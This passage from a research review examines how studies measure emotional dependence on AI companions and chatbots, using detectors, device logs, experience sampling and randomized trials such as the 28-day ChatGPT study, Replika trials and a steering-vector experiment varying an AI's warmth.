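$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where precision, $P$, is the share of flagged messages that really show the behaviour, and recall, $R$, is the share of messages showing the behaviour that the detector flags. A perfect score is 1. For 12 of the 14 behaviours, at least one detector passed the researchers' threshold of 0.70, along with a second test of balance. The best score was 0.96 for claims of exclusivity and 0.78 for emotional dependence. Some of the high scores rest on very few people. Distress about the bond, for instance, also scored 0.96 but appeared in only two transcripts.

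These scores would fall sharply in ordinary use. In the test, one message in five showed the behaviour, whereas annotators found emotional dependence in only about 1.4% of users' messages overall. If the detector's precision and recall were both 0.78, it would have wrongly flagged about 5% of the test messages without the behaviour. In 10,000 ordinary messages, it would flag about 110 correctly and 530 wrongly, so only about one flag in six would be right. The real result might be better, because the researchers deliberately included difficult examples among the messages without the behaviour. Several flags from one person over several weeks would also be stronger evidence than a single flag.

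The detectors failed completely on two behaviours, compulsively returning to the AI and no longer needing to talk to other people. Annotators had found only one example of the first and five of the second, too few for a fair test. Nguyen and colleagues also point out that transcripts are poor evidence for these behaviours. A compulsion to return shows mainly in the timing of sessions, and users may never mention a friend they are neglecting. Among the 63 donors whose files had usable timestamps, the median chat history covered about two and a half hours, which is little time in which to observe dependence developing.

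A separate group at Carnegie Mellon University is studying early warning signs, but its research is at a much earlier stage. Lindahl (2026) explains in *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* that the group is examining court documents from cases of alleged harm, because private chats are hard to obtain, and exploring simulated conversations between chatbots and artificial users. Court cases can show how a relationship escalated before a disaster, but not how many relationships looked similar at the same point and did no harm, which researchers would need to know to calculate the rate of false alarms.

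China requires AI companion platforms to detect emotional distress, intervene in crises and limit excessive use, Xinhua (2026) reports. The rules took effect on 15 July 2026 and apply to services that simulate human personality and provide continuing emotional interaction, including AI companions, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). An earlier draft would have required providers to intervene when users showed signs of addiction, according to The Standard's *China issues drafts rules to regulate AI with human like interaction*.

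Distress and excessive use are imperfect signs of dependence. A person whose companion keeps her calm may show no distress until she loses access to it. A limit on minutes would affect Ana long before Ben. Monitoring also reduces privacy, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that it could become a form of surveillance.

### Time on the device

Software on a phone can record the use of many services, while a platform's log covers only its own. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications Use Among US Youth*, Maheux, Akre-Bhide and colleagues (2026) analysed records collected between September 2024 and April 2025 by a parental monitoring app on the devices of 6,488 Americans aged 4 to 17. About a third (2,072) had used a generative AI app. Of the 17 apps with at least ten users, seven were marketed for companionship.

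Among those who used AI, the mean was 2.37 minutes a day, but the median was 0.18 minutes, or about 11 seconds. The mean is thirteen times the median because a few young people used AI far more than the rest, with the heaviest user averaging 172.5 minutes a day. A study of a hundred typical teenagers could easily miss every heavy user, and a parent could learn almost nothing about an individual child from an average.

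The records also show when use took place. Of the whole sample, 12.5% had used an AI app at least once between 10 p.m. and 4 a.m., and the heaviest night-time user averaged 84 minutes in those hours. People asked about this in a survey are unlikely to remember the times well, and teenagers may not want to report them.

The monitoring app detected use mainly from typing, so it missed spoken conversations. It also missed chats in a web browser and did not record why the young people were chatting or what they felt. The sample came from families who had bought monitoring software, and children who know a parent is watching may chat elsewhere. Maheux and colleagues had about 140 days of records per child, enough to check whether a child's use rose above its earlier level, but they reported averages over the whole period.

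Research on screen time in general gives good reason to measure duration with logs rather than self-reports. In *Momentary Mood and Affiliation Following Social Interactions in the Digital Age*, Bilston, Daniels and colleagues cite several studies and meta-analyses in which people's estimates differed markedly from recorded use. In one of them, 42% of participants overestimated their time online and 26% underestimated it, so researchers can't correct the error by subtracting a standard amount from everyone's answer. Using logs may not change the conclusions about mental health, though. They also cite a meta-analysis in which the link between social media and mental health did not depend on whether researchers had used logs or self-reports.

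As with memories of mood, errors in self-reported use could hide the onset of dependence only if they change over time. If someone stops noticing her sessions as they become a habit, her estimates could stay flat while her logged use rises. The screen-time studies do not establish whether this happens with AI companions.

### What timestamps can and cannot date

Timestamps let a researcher compare each week of a person's use with that person's own baseline and identify the day a change occurred, but the change is hard to interpret.

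| Change in the log | Possible sign of dependence | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Chats begin to run past midnight | Needing the AI in order to sleep | Night shifts, homework |
| Sessions become more frequent | Turning to the AI more readily when upset | A new project, a new feature |
| Heavy use resumes after a break | A failed attempt to stop | A holiday, an exam period |
| Use stops altogether | None; it may mean recovery | A move to another app or to a browser |

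Usage logs record exactly when someone stops using an AI companion and when she returns, which is better than asking her months later whether she took a break. But only she knows why she stopped. Her return suggests loss of control if she was trying to quit, but not if she was just on a camping trip. A short question on the day she returns would settle whether she had been trying to quit.

A full transcript can help explain why people use an AI companion, since they sometimes tell the chatbot. Transcripts are least useful for studying what happens away from the chat. They don't record distress at separation when it occurs, and displaced human contact is equally hard to detect. A phone can log calls and messages to friends, but not a dinner that someone skipped to stay home with an AI companion. A drop in messages could also mean that the user now sees friends in person.

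### Logs paired with momentary questions

Researchers studying other uses of phones have combined logs with experience sampling. Bilston and colleagues collected recorded app times from 190 people aged 18 to 24, then asked them three times a day for a week how they had felt after a recent social interaction. More time on social media and messaging apps was associated with more anxiety, while total phone time was not. In the momentary reports, people felt less positive after online interactions than after meeting in person. The researchers needed the prompts to learn how people felt and the logs to measure total app time reliably. The effects were small, and the app times came from the phones' settings before the week of prompts, so the researchers could not match a particular session to the feeling that followed it.

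*Researching the Links Between Smartphone Behavior and Adolescent Well-being With the FUTURE-WP4*, by Elavsky, Blahošová and colleagues, describes a Czech project with a design better suited to following change. The year-long study of 203 adolescents has four two-week bursts of data collection, so researchers can examine short-term fluctuation within a burst and slower change between bursts. During each burst, an app on the participant's own phone records which apps are in use and sends four short surveys a day. Participants can also start a report themselves when something online upsets them. They answered about 72% of the surveys in the first burst. The app also extracts text from screenshots, and software removes names because the messages include the words of people who never agreed to take part.

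This design would still miss an onset of dependence on an AI companion that began and ended between two bursts. Running the log all year would help, and would require no daily effort from participants. Elavsky and colleagues' app can also send surveys triggered by phone activity, so a researcher could ask how a participant feels after her first chat at 3 a.m. or her first session in a month. Some surveys would still have to come at random times to catch distress when participants are away from the companion.

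## The 28-day ChatGPT trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is a sister study to OpenAI's analysis of ChatGPT conversations. Researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI controlled how participants used the chatbot and questioned them repeatedly. They asked participants to talk to ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 finished.

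The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine versions of the task, which combined three ways of talking to ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended, in which people could discuss anything). If the people who finished were split evenly, each group would have about 109 people.

Participants answered short questions every day but completed the scales for the four main outcomes (loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the AI, and problematic use) only weekly. They were asked whether they would rather talk to a human or an AI about personal issues only at the start and end. The trial therefore measured dependence like a panel survey with weekly waves, though these were much closer together than the waves of the panels described earlier. It also logged participants' actual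 use.

### Minutes that participants chose

The result that drew most attention concerned time. People who used the chatbot for longer each day finished the month lonelier, less sociable, more dependent and with more problematic use, after adjustment for their earlier scores. In simplified form, the model is

$$Y_i^{\text{end}} = \alpha + \rho\,Y_i^{\text{start}} + \theta z_i + e_i, \qquad z_i = \frac{m_i - \bar{m}}{s}$$

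where $Y_i$ is person $i$'s score on one of the outcomes, $m_i$ is that person's average daily minutes, $\bar{m}$ is the average across everyone and $s$ is the standard deviation of minutes. The coefficient $\theta$ was positive for loneliness, dependence and problematic use and negative for socialising.

Fang and colleagues standardised daily minutes, so $\theta$ describes a difference of one standard deviation, not one minute. The figure per minute would be $\theta/s$, where $s$ is the standard deviation in minutes, but they did not publish $s$. For the same $\theta$, the figure per minute would be three times as large if $s$ were two minutes as it would be if $s$ were six.

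The associations were also small. Starting loneliness predicted final loneliness with a coefficient of 0.877, so there was little left for other factors to explain. The largest interaction between conversation topic and daily use was about 0.05, for socialising in the non-personal groups.

A bigger problem is that the trial randomly assigned the voice and the topic but not the minutes of use. Participants decided whether to continue past the required five minutes. As in the twelve-month panel, an event during the study, such as a quarrel with a close friend, could increase both a person's minutes and her loneliness. Adjusting for her starting loneliness score doesn't account for this, because the event happened after that score was measured.

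Nor would it help to analyse the change in loneliness instead of its final level. Subtracting the starting score from both sides gives

$$Y_i^{\text{end}} - Y_i^{\text{start}} = \alpha + (\rho - 1)\,Y_i^{\text{start}} + \theta z_i + e_i$$

and $\theta$ is exactly the same number as before. If lonelier people chat more, noise in the starting score could also produce a small positive $\theta$ for loneliness, as it could in the panel.

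The weekly scores and the log would support a better analysis, a test of whether weeks in which someone chats more than usual come before or after weeks in which she is lonelier than usual. The minutes of use still wouldn't be randomly assigned, but the analysis would at least show the order in which the quarrel, the chatting and the loneliness occurred.

### Two versions of the same trial

The abstract of the March 2025 version reported mixed results across the nine conditions. Voice chatbots at first seemed better than text at reducing loneliness and dependence, but the advantage shrank among heavy users, especially with the neutral voice. Personal topics were associated with slightly more loneliness and somewhat less dependence than open-ended conversations, while non-personal topics were associated with more dependence among heavy users.

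The later version, Fang, Liu and colleagues' *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), drops nearly all of this. Its abstract reports no significant effects of the experimental conditions and emphasizes that people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes whatever their condition. People who trusted the chatbot more and found it more socially attractive also tended to be more dependent. Both versions report the same number of participants and the same count of more than 300,000 messages, and they differ mostly in which analysis the researchers trusted.

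The later reading is better, and the first version already contained the evidence for it. In one of its models, which followed people across the weeks and accounted for the similarity between each person's answers, the conditions did not differ significantly. The more striking findings came from regressions that also included daily minutes of use, and often the interaction of minutes with condition. Splitting the groups by minutes undoes part of the randomisation. If an engaging voice keeps lonely people talking while text keeps talkative people typing, the heavy users of voice will differ from the heavy users of text, even though the full groups were alike on the first day.

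The estimates from those regressions may also be less precise than reported. The March tables list 981 observations but 4,896 residual degrees of freedom (observations minus estimated coefficients). Five rows for each of 981 people, minus nine coefficients, would give 4,896, so the software seems to have treated each person's weekly rows as separate people. If so, the standard errors could be too small by a factor of up to $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.2, and a result reported as three standard errors from zero might be only 1.3 away. The same problem would affect the coefficients for daily minutes in those tables.

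"No significant effects" does not rule out real effects, particularly on a rare outcome. If 2% of participants (an invented figure) became dependent during the month and their scores rose by two points, the overall average would rise by only 0.04. That 2% would be about 20 people, or two in each of the nine groups, so comparing group averages is a poor way to detect such cases.

### Why the trial could hardly see an onset

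Participants first answered the dependence questions after a week of use. This is somewhat reasonable, since it is odd to ask people how much they need a chatbot they have not used, but it leaves the trial without a baseline. If someone's score rose from 1.0 to 1.8 in the first week, while the chatbot was new, and then stayed there, the trial would record 1.8 every week. An analysis that adjusts for this first recorded score would remove the entire rise. The researchers could have asked existing ChatGPT users about their current use before the trial began.

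The scores were also very low, with a mean dependence of 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. At most 22.5% of people could have scored 3 or more, and that would require everyone else to score exactly 1, so the real share was surely much smaller. Researchers call this a floor effect. When most people are already at the bottom of a scale, it can't measure how they differ or whether any of them improve.

Scores at the floor of the scale can still serve as a baseline for detecting the onset of dependence, because a sudden 2.5 would stand out against a long run of 1s. But the questions can miss early dependence. They ask about needing the AI and being unable to do without it, which suits people who are already in some difficulty. Someone who has just begun to open the app whenever she is upset can truthfully answer 1 to all of them. A scale for detecting onset also needs milder items that ordinary users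 would sometimes endorse, such as reaching for the chatbot or wishing it were there.

Participants averaged 5.32 minutes a day, barely more than the five they had agreed to, and even the heaviest user averaged under 28. For most of them, the chatbot was an assigned daily task. People who become dependent presumably return because they want to, and OpenAI's platform data suggest that strong emotional use is concentrated in a few heavy users. A month of assigned chats is unlikely to produce such a user. A later trial of companion AI tried to produce dependence by varying how strongly the AI sought a relationship.

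There was no group without a chatbot either. The March version reported that participants were less lonely on average at the end than at the beginning, but their loneliness might have fallen anyway, or the daily attention of a study might have cheered them up. Guingrich and Graziano (2025) avoided this problem in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, a three-week trial with 183 people, by giving the control group word games to play, so that they also had a daily task on a screen but no companion.

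Zhao and colleagues addressed the missing comparison by taking AI assistants away. Two weeks without them lowered loneliness by about 0.10 standard deviations relative to the control group. Daily minutes of use made no difference to the effect (an interaction of 0.002), although the heaviest users should have benefited most if each extra minute made people lonelier. People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer did benefit more (−0.109). These results count against treating minutes as a dose, but they can't settle what heavy emotional use does, because the minutes were self-reported and most of the use was for work.

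Daily experience sampling also added to Zhao and colleagues' trial by showing change over time. People without AI reported more social interactions each day than the control group, and the difference grew over the two weeks.

### A shift in whom people would rather talk to

One result that does appear to have changed during the MIT and OpenAI trial is whom participants would choose to talk to about personal issues. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) re-examined this choice. Participants preferred humans at the start, and the changes after 28 days depended on what they had been talking about.

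| Assigned conversations | Preference for a human | Preference for an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | −10.3% | +11.6% |
| Open-ended | −5.4% | +9.5% |
| Non-personal | Negligible change | Negligible change |

This comparison is between randomly assigned groups, so it is better evidence of cause than the findings about minutes of use, provided that similar people dropped out of each group. The non-personal groups also serve as a partial control, since they too used ChatGPT for a month and answered the same questions. Their preferences hardly changed. The finding doesn't contradict the later abstract, which is about the four main outcomes.

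Shi and colleagues see the shift as path dependence, meaning that earlier choices make some later choices easier than others. On their account, people rarely set out to find an AI confidant. Someone asks for help with a tense email, complains about the colleague it is addressed to, and gets a kinder answer than she expected. Next time she goes to the AI sooner. Because it is available at any hour and never distracted, talking to a friend begins to seem like more trouble. If this is right, the shift often begins in chats about something else.

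The shift is not necessarily an early sign of dependence, since people can prefer something without needing it. Ben might decide that ChatGPT is better than his brother for talking over money worries, yet not miss it during a week without it. He may have learned that the chatbot is good at this, which the people discussing non-personal topics had less chance to discover. The question may also have influenced the answers, since the researchers had spent a month asking people to discuss personal matters with an AI and then asked whether they would like to. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that stated preferences may not match what people do.

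The trial's own dependence scores don't support the idea. The group with personal topics had the largest shift in preference, yet in the March 2025 tables it scored slightly lower on dependence than the open-ended group. Dependence may follow preference by several months, in which case the trial ended too soon, or the two may be largely unrelated. These data can't show which explanation is right, because dependence scores were close to the minimum and preference was measured only twice.

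This shift in preference still seems worth following, because it could come early and because most people can answer the question without having a problem. A study could test whether it comes early by asking about preference and dependence every week for a year and checking whether a person's dependence tends to rise after her preference shifts. Experience sampling could also replace the hypothetical choice with a real one. After someone reports being upset, the next prompt could ask whom she turned to and whether anyone else was available. The trial's question doesn't distinguish someone who talks to an AI at 3 a.m. because her friends are asleep from someone who does so while her husband is in the next room.

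### How quickly a new chatbot catches up

A smaller study gives some idea of how feelings about a new chatbot develop from week to week. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) recruited existing users of Replika and Character.AI and gave them a GPT-4.1 chatbot that simply listened and replied. Participants talked to it once a week for four weeks and rated it after each session on the scales they had already used to rate their own companions. There were 110 participants in the first week and 84 in the fourth.

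The gap between the new chatbot and the participant's own companion widened significantly in the second week on 16 of 22 measures. It generally began to close from the third week. The table shows the gaps for the measures closest to dependence, in points on a seven-point scale. Positive numbers mean that participants scored their own companion higher.

| Measure | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
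|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attachment | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Thinking about it a lot | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| Urge to use it more and more | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Restlessness without it | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The weekly attachment ratings show a fall and a recovery between the first and last weeks. Measurements from only those two weeks, when the gaps were 0.30 and 0.24, would have suggested little change. The first week's scores probably reflect old habits more than the new chatbot, since people's ratings of their own companions strongly predicted their ratings of this one. The same may be true of anyone who enters a trial already using a companion, which makes even a first-day baseline hard to interpret.

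Hwang and colleagues overstate their findings when they conclude that people can form this kind of relationship in as few as four conversations. Twenty-six people dropped out, and if those who disliked the chatbot were the most likely to leave, the average would have risen even if nobody came to like it more. The researchers also estimated when most of the gaps would disappear, generally between the fifth and eighth sessions, by extending a fitted curve beyond their data.

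Restlessness without the chatbot, the measure nearest to distress at separation, showed no convergence. Participants saw the new chatbot once a week and still had their own companions at home, so they had very little occasion to miss it. The result may still mean that attachment forms faster than need, which would help researchers decide how long a study should run.

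## Daily ratings of loneliness in companion trials

Weekly scores can show how feelings about a chatbot change within a month, but not how someone feels just before and after a conversation, or whether any benefit lasts until the next day. Researchers have tested these short-term effects in shorter trials, some with daily questions. Conversations tend to make people feel better for a while, but people given a chatbot did not become less lonely over the whole period than a comparison group in any of these trials.

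### Two weeks with Replika

In *Connect With Me*, Christoforakos, Feicht and colleagues (2021) asked 58 people to install Replika and talk to it by text for at least five minutes a day. Participants received a short questionnaire each day for two weeks. They rated how intense the day's conversation had been, from small talk to their innermost thoughts, and chose one of seven pairs of increasingly overlapping circles to show how close they felt to the chatbot. Once a week, they reported their daily minutes of use from their phone's screen-time record, so these figures did not depend on memory.

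Average use fell from 18.5 minutes on the first day to 8.5 on the last, while closeness rose from 1.82 to 2.31 on the seven-point scale. Someone who saw only the usage log would probably conclude that people were losing interest. The daily ratings also show roughly when closeness rose, since there was no clear further increase after the third day.

The evidence for the increase is weaker than the sample size suggests, because participants could stay in the analysis without completing every daily questionnaire, and only 24 people contributed to the comparison of first-day and last-day closeness. If people who cared less about Replika skipped more questionnaires, the ratings would overstate how close the group felt. Closeness also does not always grow with time. Guingrich and Graziano describe an earlier three-week study in which 118 people had seven short chats with a chatbot called Mitsuku.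 Participants found it less appealing and told it less about themselves as the weeks passed.

For their main analysis, Christoforakos and colleagues averaged each person's conversation length and intensity over the fortnight. People with longer conversations felt more connected to Replika at the end (a correlation of 0.39), as did people with more intense ones (0.59). These correlations compare different people. The researchers could also have used the daily data to test whether the same person felt closer to Replika the day after an unusually intense conversation. People who felt more connected were no less keen to socialise with other humans. The researchers did not measure loneliness, and they ran the study in August 2020, when the pandemic was limiting social life.

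### Before and after each session

De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) provide the clearest evidence on momentary relief from loneliness in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*. In the longest of their six studies, they randomly assigned American adults to three groups. One group talked to a friendly GPT-4 chatbot called Jessie for 15 minutes a day for a week and rated their loneliness before and after each session. A control group only rated their loneliness once a day. A third group imagined a week with such a chatbot and predicted how they would feel.

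On a 100-point scale, loneliness averaged 36.64 before a session and 30.74 after it. This drop of 5.9 points is small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, but it appeared on every day of the week. People rated how they felt at that moment, so the ratings avoid the recall errors that affect surveys covering several months.

Whether the relief lasted is a separate question, and the researchers' statistical model helps to answer it. Write $L$ for loneliness, $d$ for the day and $B$ for the time of the rating, with $B = 1$ before a session and $B = 0$ after it. Leaving out differences between people, the published coefficients give

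$$L = \text{constant} + 7.61\,B - 0.92\,d - 0.43\,B d$$

The drop from a session on day $d$ is therefore $7.61 - 0.43d$, which averages 5.9 over seven days, as it should. Ratings after sessions fell by 0.92 points a day. Ratings before sessions fell by $0.92 + 0.43 = 1.35$ points a day, or about 8 points between the first day and the last.

Loneliness also fell by 1.42 points a day in the control group, whose members had no chatbot, so the decline alone doesn't show that Jessie had a lasting benefit. People who talked to Jessie probably began each day's session no better off than they would have been without it. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that people may have experienced the daily check-ins as caring.

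A simple calculation shows how much would have built up if the relief had lasted. Suppose each session lowers loneliness by $r$ points and a share $c$ of that relief survives until the next session. After $n$ sessions, the starting level would be lower by

$$r\,(c + c^2 + \dots + c^n)$$

With $r = 5.9$ and six earlier sessions, the last day's starting level would be 5.8 points lower if half the relief carried over from each day to the next, and 1.5 points lower if a fifth did. A 5.8-point difference is hard to reconcile with the near-identical trends in the two groups, but a study of this size could have missed a difference of 1.5 points.

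De Freitas and colleagues also compared chatbot users' post-session ratings with the control group's daily ratings, and found significantly lower loneliness among the chatbot users on four of the seven days. This comparison favors the chatbot because its users rated their loneliness just after a pleasant activity, while the control group did so at no particular moment. The working paper's abstract nevertheless presents the result as a reduction in loneliness over a week. The abstract of the journal version, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), describes momentary reductions after use, which fits the data better.

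In the chatbot group, 23% of participants dropped out, compared with 14% of the control group, probably because each day took about 20 minutes with the chatbot and less than two without it. Anyone who missed a day could not continue. People who got nothing from Jessie may have been the most likely to leave, but the results were similar when the researchers included those who dropped out.

Asking people about their loneliness beforehand does not seem to have caused the relief either. In a separate experiment, 713 people rated their loneliness after a single session but not before it. Those who had talked to the companion gave an average rating of 25.62, compared with 36.91 among people given a chatbot that could only help with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion. Participants could still have guessed what the researchers hoped to find.

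### Relief that people did not expect

People seem to underestimate how much talking to a chatbot will ease their loneliness. In a single-session experiment, De Freitas and colleagues asked 54 people how lonely and disconnected they expected to feel after 15 minutes with an AI chatbot. The average prediction was 43.56, and the average rating afterwards was 34.46. People were also too pessimistic about watching YouTube, so the error isn't specific to AI.

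In the week-long study, people who only imagined using the chatbot predicted an average drop in loneliness of 4.37 points, while those who used it reported an average drop of 5.91. This difference was statistically significant only if each day's rating counts as separate evidence. It was not significant on any single day, or in the model that accounted for repeated answers from the same person (p = 0.174).

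If people do underestimate the relief, this could affect how dependence starts. Someone who tries a companion out of curiosity and feels better than she expected has a new reason to come back. A survey of intentions before first use would miss this, but ratings around the first few sessions could catch it. The relief was largest on the first day, so a study that begins even a week after someone installs the app may be too late to capture it.

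### A chatbot, a stranger or a diary

The British Columbia laboratory behind the twelve-month panel compared a chatbot with a human in *Is a Random Human Peer Better than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*. Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues randomly assigned 296 first-semester university students to one of three daily activities for two weeks: texting an unfamiliar first-year student, texting a chatbot called Sam, or writing a one-sentence journal entry. The researchers designed Sam to listen, validate feelings and check in as a caring friend would. Students completed a short survey every day and a loneliness scale before the trial and on day 15, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*.

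404 Media reports that after two weeks, loneliness had fallen by about 9% among students who texted another student, and by about 2% both among those who chatted with the chatbot Sam and among those who wrote in a journal. But students were in a less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after writing in the journal.

The two findings differ in what the researchers measured as well as when, so they do not show that short-term relief fails to become long-term relief. A chatbot could improve mood every day for a year without affecting loneliness, because a person can be cheerful and still lack friends. De Freitas and colleagues provide better evidence on whether relief lasts because they asked the same loneliness questions before and after sessions and across the week.

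The human partners also had advantages unrelated to texting. *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) reports that the paired students met briefly in person before they began, and that a third of the students in that group exchanged contact details at the end. A fellow student can also suggest lunch, which the chatbot, Sam, can't. The trial therefore compares a chatbot with a possible new friend, and it leaves open how a chatbot would compare with an anonymous person who could only be reached by text.

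Most students were not very lonely to begin with, so the finding may not apply to people who are severely isolated. Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, suggests that chatbots might be more valuable to them. The students' low initial loneliness also limited how far any group could improve, but this can't fully explain Sam's poor result, since loneliness did fall among the students with human partners.

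### Three weeks of Replika or word games

Guingrich and Graziano ran a longer trial but measured loneliness less often. Participants spent at least ten minutes a day on either Replika or word games and answered surveys on days 1, 7, 14 and 21. Of the 183 who started, 155 finished. The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, a broader measure of social health, or how much they thought the activity had affected their relationships.

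On days 7 and 14, people using Replika reported more desire for company, support or someone to talk to than people playing word games (1.95 versus 1.46 on a five-point scale on day 7). The groups did not differ on day 1 or day 21, so a before-and-after design would have missed this difference. Replika might have made people want human contact, or left them wanting more of something it could not supply. The difference might also be due to chance, since the study tested five outcomes on several days.

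Although the overall result was null, people who wanted more social connection at the start tended to see Replika as more humanlike (a correlation of 0.40), meaning they credited it with feelings, consciousness or intentions. Those who saw it as more humanlike reported a larger effect on their social lives (0.52), and generally a more positive one. Guingrich and Graziano estimate that seeing the chatbot as humanlike accounts for about 57% of the link between wanting connection and reporting an effect. However, they did not randomise how humanlike the chatbot seemed, so another trait, such as general enthusiasm for AI, might explain part of the pattern.

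Seeing Replika as humanlike was not related to scores on the social health scale. People who believed it had helped their relationships did not have measurably better ones. If researchers had used a retrospective survey and asked only whether the companion had helped, they would have recorded this belief as a benefit.

The researchers waited until the final interview to ask for permission to collect participants' chats, since people may write differently if they know someone will read their messages. This is a sensible precaution for any study that combines prompts with transcripts, though it risks losing the most private conversations when people refuse. Participants were still observed during the study, because they submitted time-stamped screenshots of each day's session. The researchers had also asked them not to tell Replika anything sensitive, which may have kept out some of the conversations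 most relevant to dependence.

### A larger trial with a worse result

The small trials leave open the possibility that daily chatting makes people slightly lonelier. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) found such an effect in France in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* They asked half their participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI of their choice for 28 days. Compared with people who carried on as usual, this group became lonelier and less satisfied with life, felt more depressed and ate more dinners alone. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that the trial had 12,365 participants and that those assigned to chat found their conversations more pleasant than the control group did.

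Sample size may explain why only this trial found harm. With $n$ people in each of two equal groups, the smallest difference that a study has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly

$$2.8\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

standard deviations, before any adjustment for starting scores. The registered plan, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), allowed for about 4,000 people per group at the end, which gives 0.06. The 21-day trial finished with about 77 per group, which gives 0.45. It could easily have missed an effect that the French trial was large enough to find. By the same reasoning, a significant result in France could reflect a very small change in the average person.

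The French researchers surveyed people only twice, four weeks apart, so they could establish that the assignment made people lonelier but not how. Fréget told Osmonbekov that some conversations might reinforce grievances or prolong rumination and leave people less inclined to go out. An evening diary could test this by recording whether someone chatted, brooded and then ate alone, or ate alone first and then chatted. The instruction to discuss personal matters every day might also have caused any brooding, in which case the result may not apply to people who use a companion only when they want to.

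### Why relief is not a measure of dependence

Ratings of loneliness, mood and closeness do not measure whether someone needs the AI, and a dependent user may report little loneliness because the companion relieves it. Guingrich and Graziano describe one trial that did measure dependence. The 89 participants used chatbots socially and emotionally for five weeks, and their attachment increased but their dependence did not.

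Short-lived relief could still contribute to dependence. People tend to repeat an action that removes an unpleasant feeling, a process psychologists call negative reinforcement. A companion works within minutes and is always available. If the loneliness returns by the next evening, the user has another reason to chat, and each repetition strengthens the habit. People who always rely on this quick relief may also stop trying slower remedies, such as joining a club or repairing a friendship. Li similarly compared chatbots to candy in comments to 404 Media, saying that candy is pleasant at the time but can be harmful in quantity.

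But plenty of harmless things bring relief that doesn't last. A cup of tea or a favourite radio programme can cheer someone up every evening without changing her life or becoming a necessity. UBC's researchers caution that their trial does not show that chatbots are harmful. To tell harmless relief from dependence, a researcher would need to see how the pattern around each session changes over time.

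| What to follow in one person | If dependence is growing | If the relief is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| How lonely she is when she opens the app | She opens it at ever milder levels | Little change |
| Chatting needed for the same relief | Increases | Little change |
| Loneliness before sessions, over months | May rise as other contact falls away | Steady or falling |
| A day without the AI | Distress beyond her usual loneliness | Mild disappointment, or nothing |

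De Freitas and colleagues collected some of the right data but fixed the sessions at 15 minutes once a day, so participants could not start sooner or chat for longer. The relief from loneliness became smaller during the week, but almost all of that decline came between the first day and the second, and the remaining trend was not significant. Fading novelty explains this pattern at least as well as tolerance does.

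People's behavior after a trial ends is a closer test of whether they want the AI. Four weeks after the Replika trial, 14 of the 65 people from the chatbot group who answered a follow-up survey (22%) said they had kept chatting after it ended, whereas 40 of 65 (62%) had kept playing word games. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) says this complicates the view that AI companions are inherently addictive. Few students in the British Columbia trial kept talking to Sam, either.

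These results are good evidence that a few weeks of assigned chatting does not make most people dependent, but they provide little information about the minority who might become so. Six of the 14 who kept using Replika were still using it at the follow-up, and nobody asked whether they could comfortably stop. A future trial could test this by asking participants to skip the chatbot on a few randomly chosen days while still sending them the usual prompts. An increase in a participant's distress on those days from one week to the next would be much more direct evidence of dependence than any fall in loneliness after a chat.

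## A four-week trial that tracked liking and wanting

The companion trials mostly did not measure distress at losing the AI. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, asked about something similar every week. The researchers, from Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to an AI for five to ten minutes each weekday for four weeks. They varied how strongly the AI tried to befriend people, and separately tracked how much participants enjoyed the conversations and how much they seemed to want more. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered a survey about a month later.

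The distinction between liking, the pleasure an activity gives, and wanting, the drive to seek it again, comes from addiction research. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, trace it to experiments on rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in brain areas linked to reward. These rats never ate or drank voluntarily, but they still showed the usual facial signs of pleasure when they tasted a sweet solution. According to the theory that followed, repeated drug use makes some people's dopamine systems overreact to reminders of the drug. They then want the drug more and more, even if their enjoyment of it stays the same or falls.

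If something similar happens with AI companions, a person's enjoyment of the chats and her desire for the next one should start to diverge before she is in serious trouble. That would be a useful early sign, but researchers can detect it only by repeatedly asking the same person about both.

### Setting the AI's friendliness

Kirk and colleagues used Llama-3.1-70B, a language model that anyone can download and alter. The model turns text into lists of numbers and transforms them in many layers before producing a reply. The researchers collected thousands of pairs of replies, each pair to the same message, with one reply warm and personal and the other cool and businesslike. They used these pairs to train another list of numbers, called a steering vector. Adding it to the model's own numbers at one of the middle layers makes warm replies more likely, and subtracting it makes cool ones more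 likely.

The five strengths are multiples of this vector. The researchers added a full copy at +1, half a copy at +0.5 and nothing at 0, and they subtracted half a copy at −0.5 and a full copy at −1. At the warm end, the AI joked, expressed feelings, claimed to have had experiences of its own and showed a personal interest in the user.

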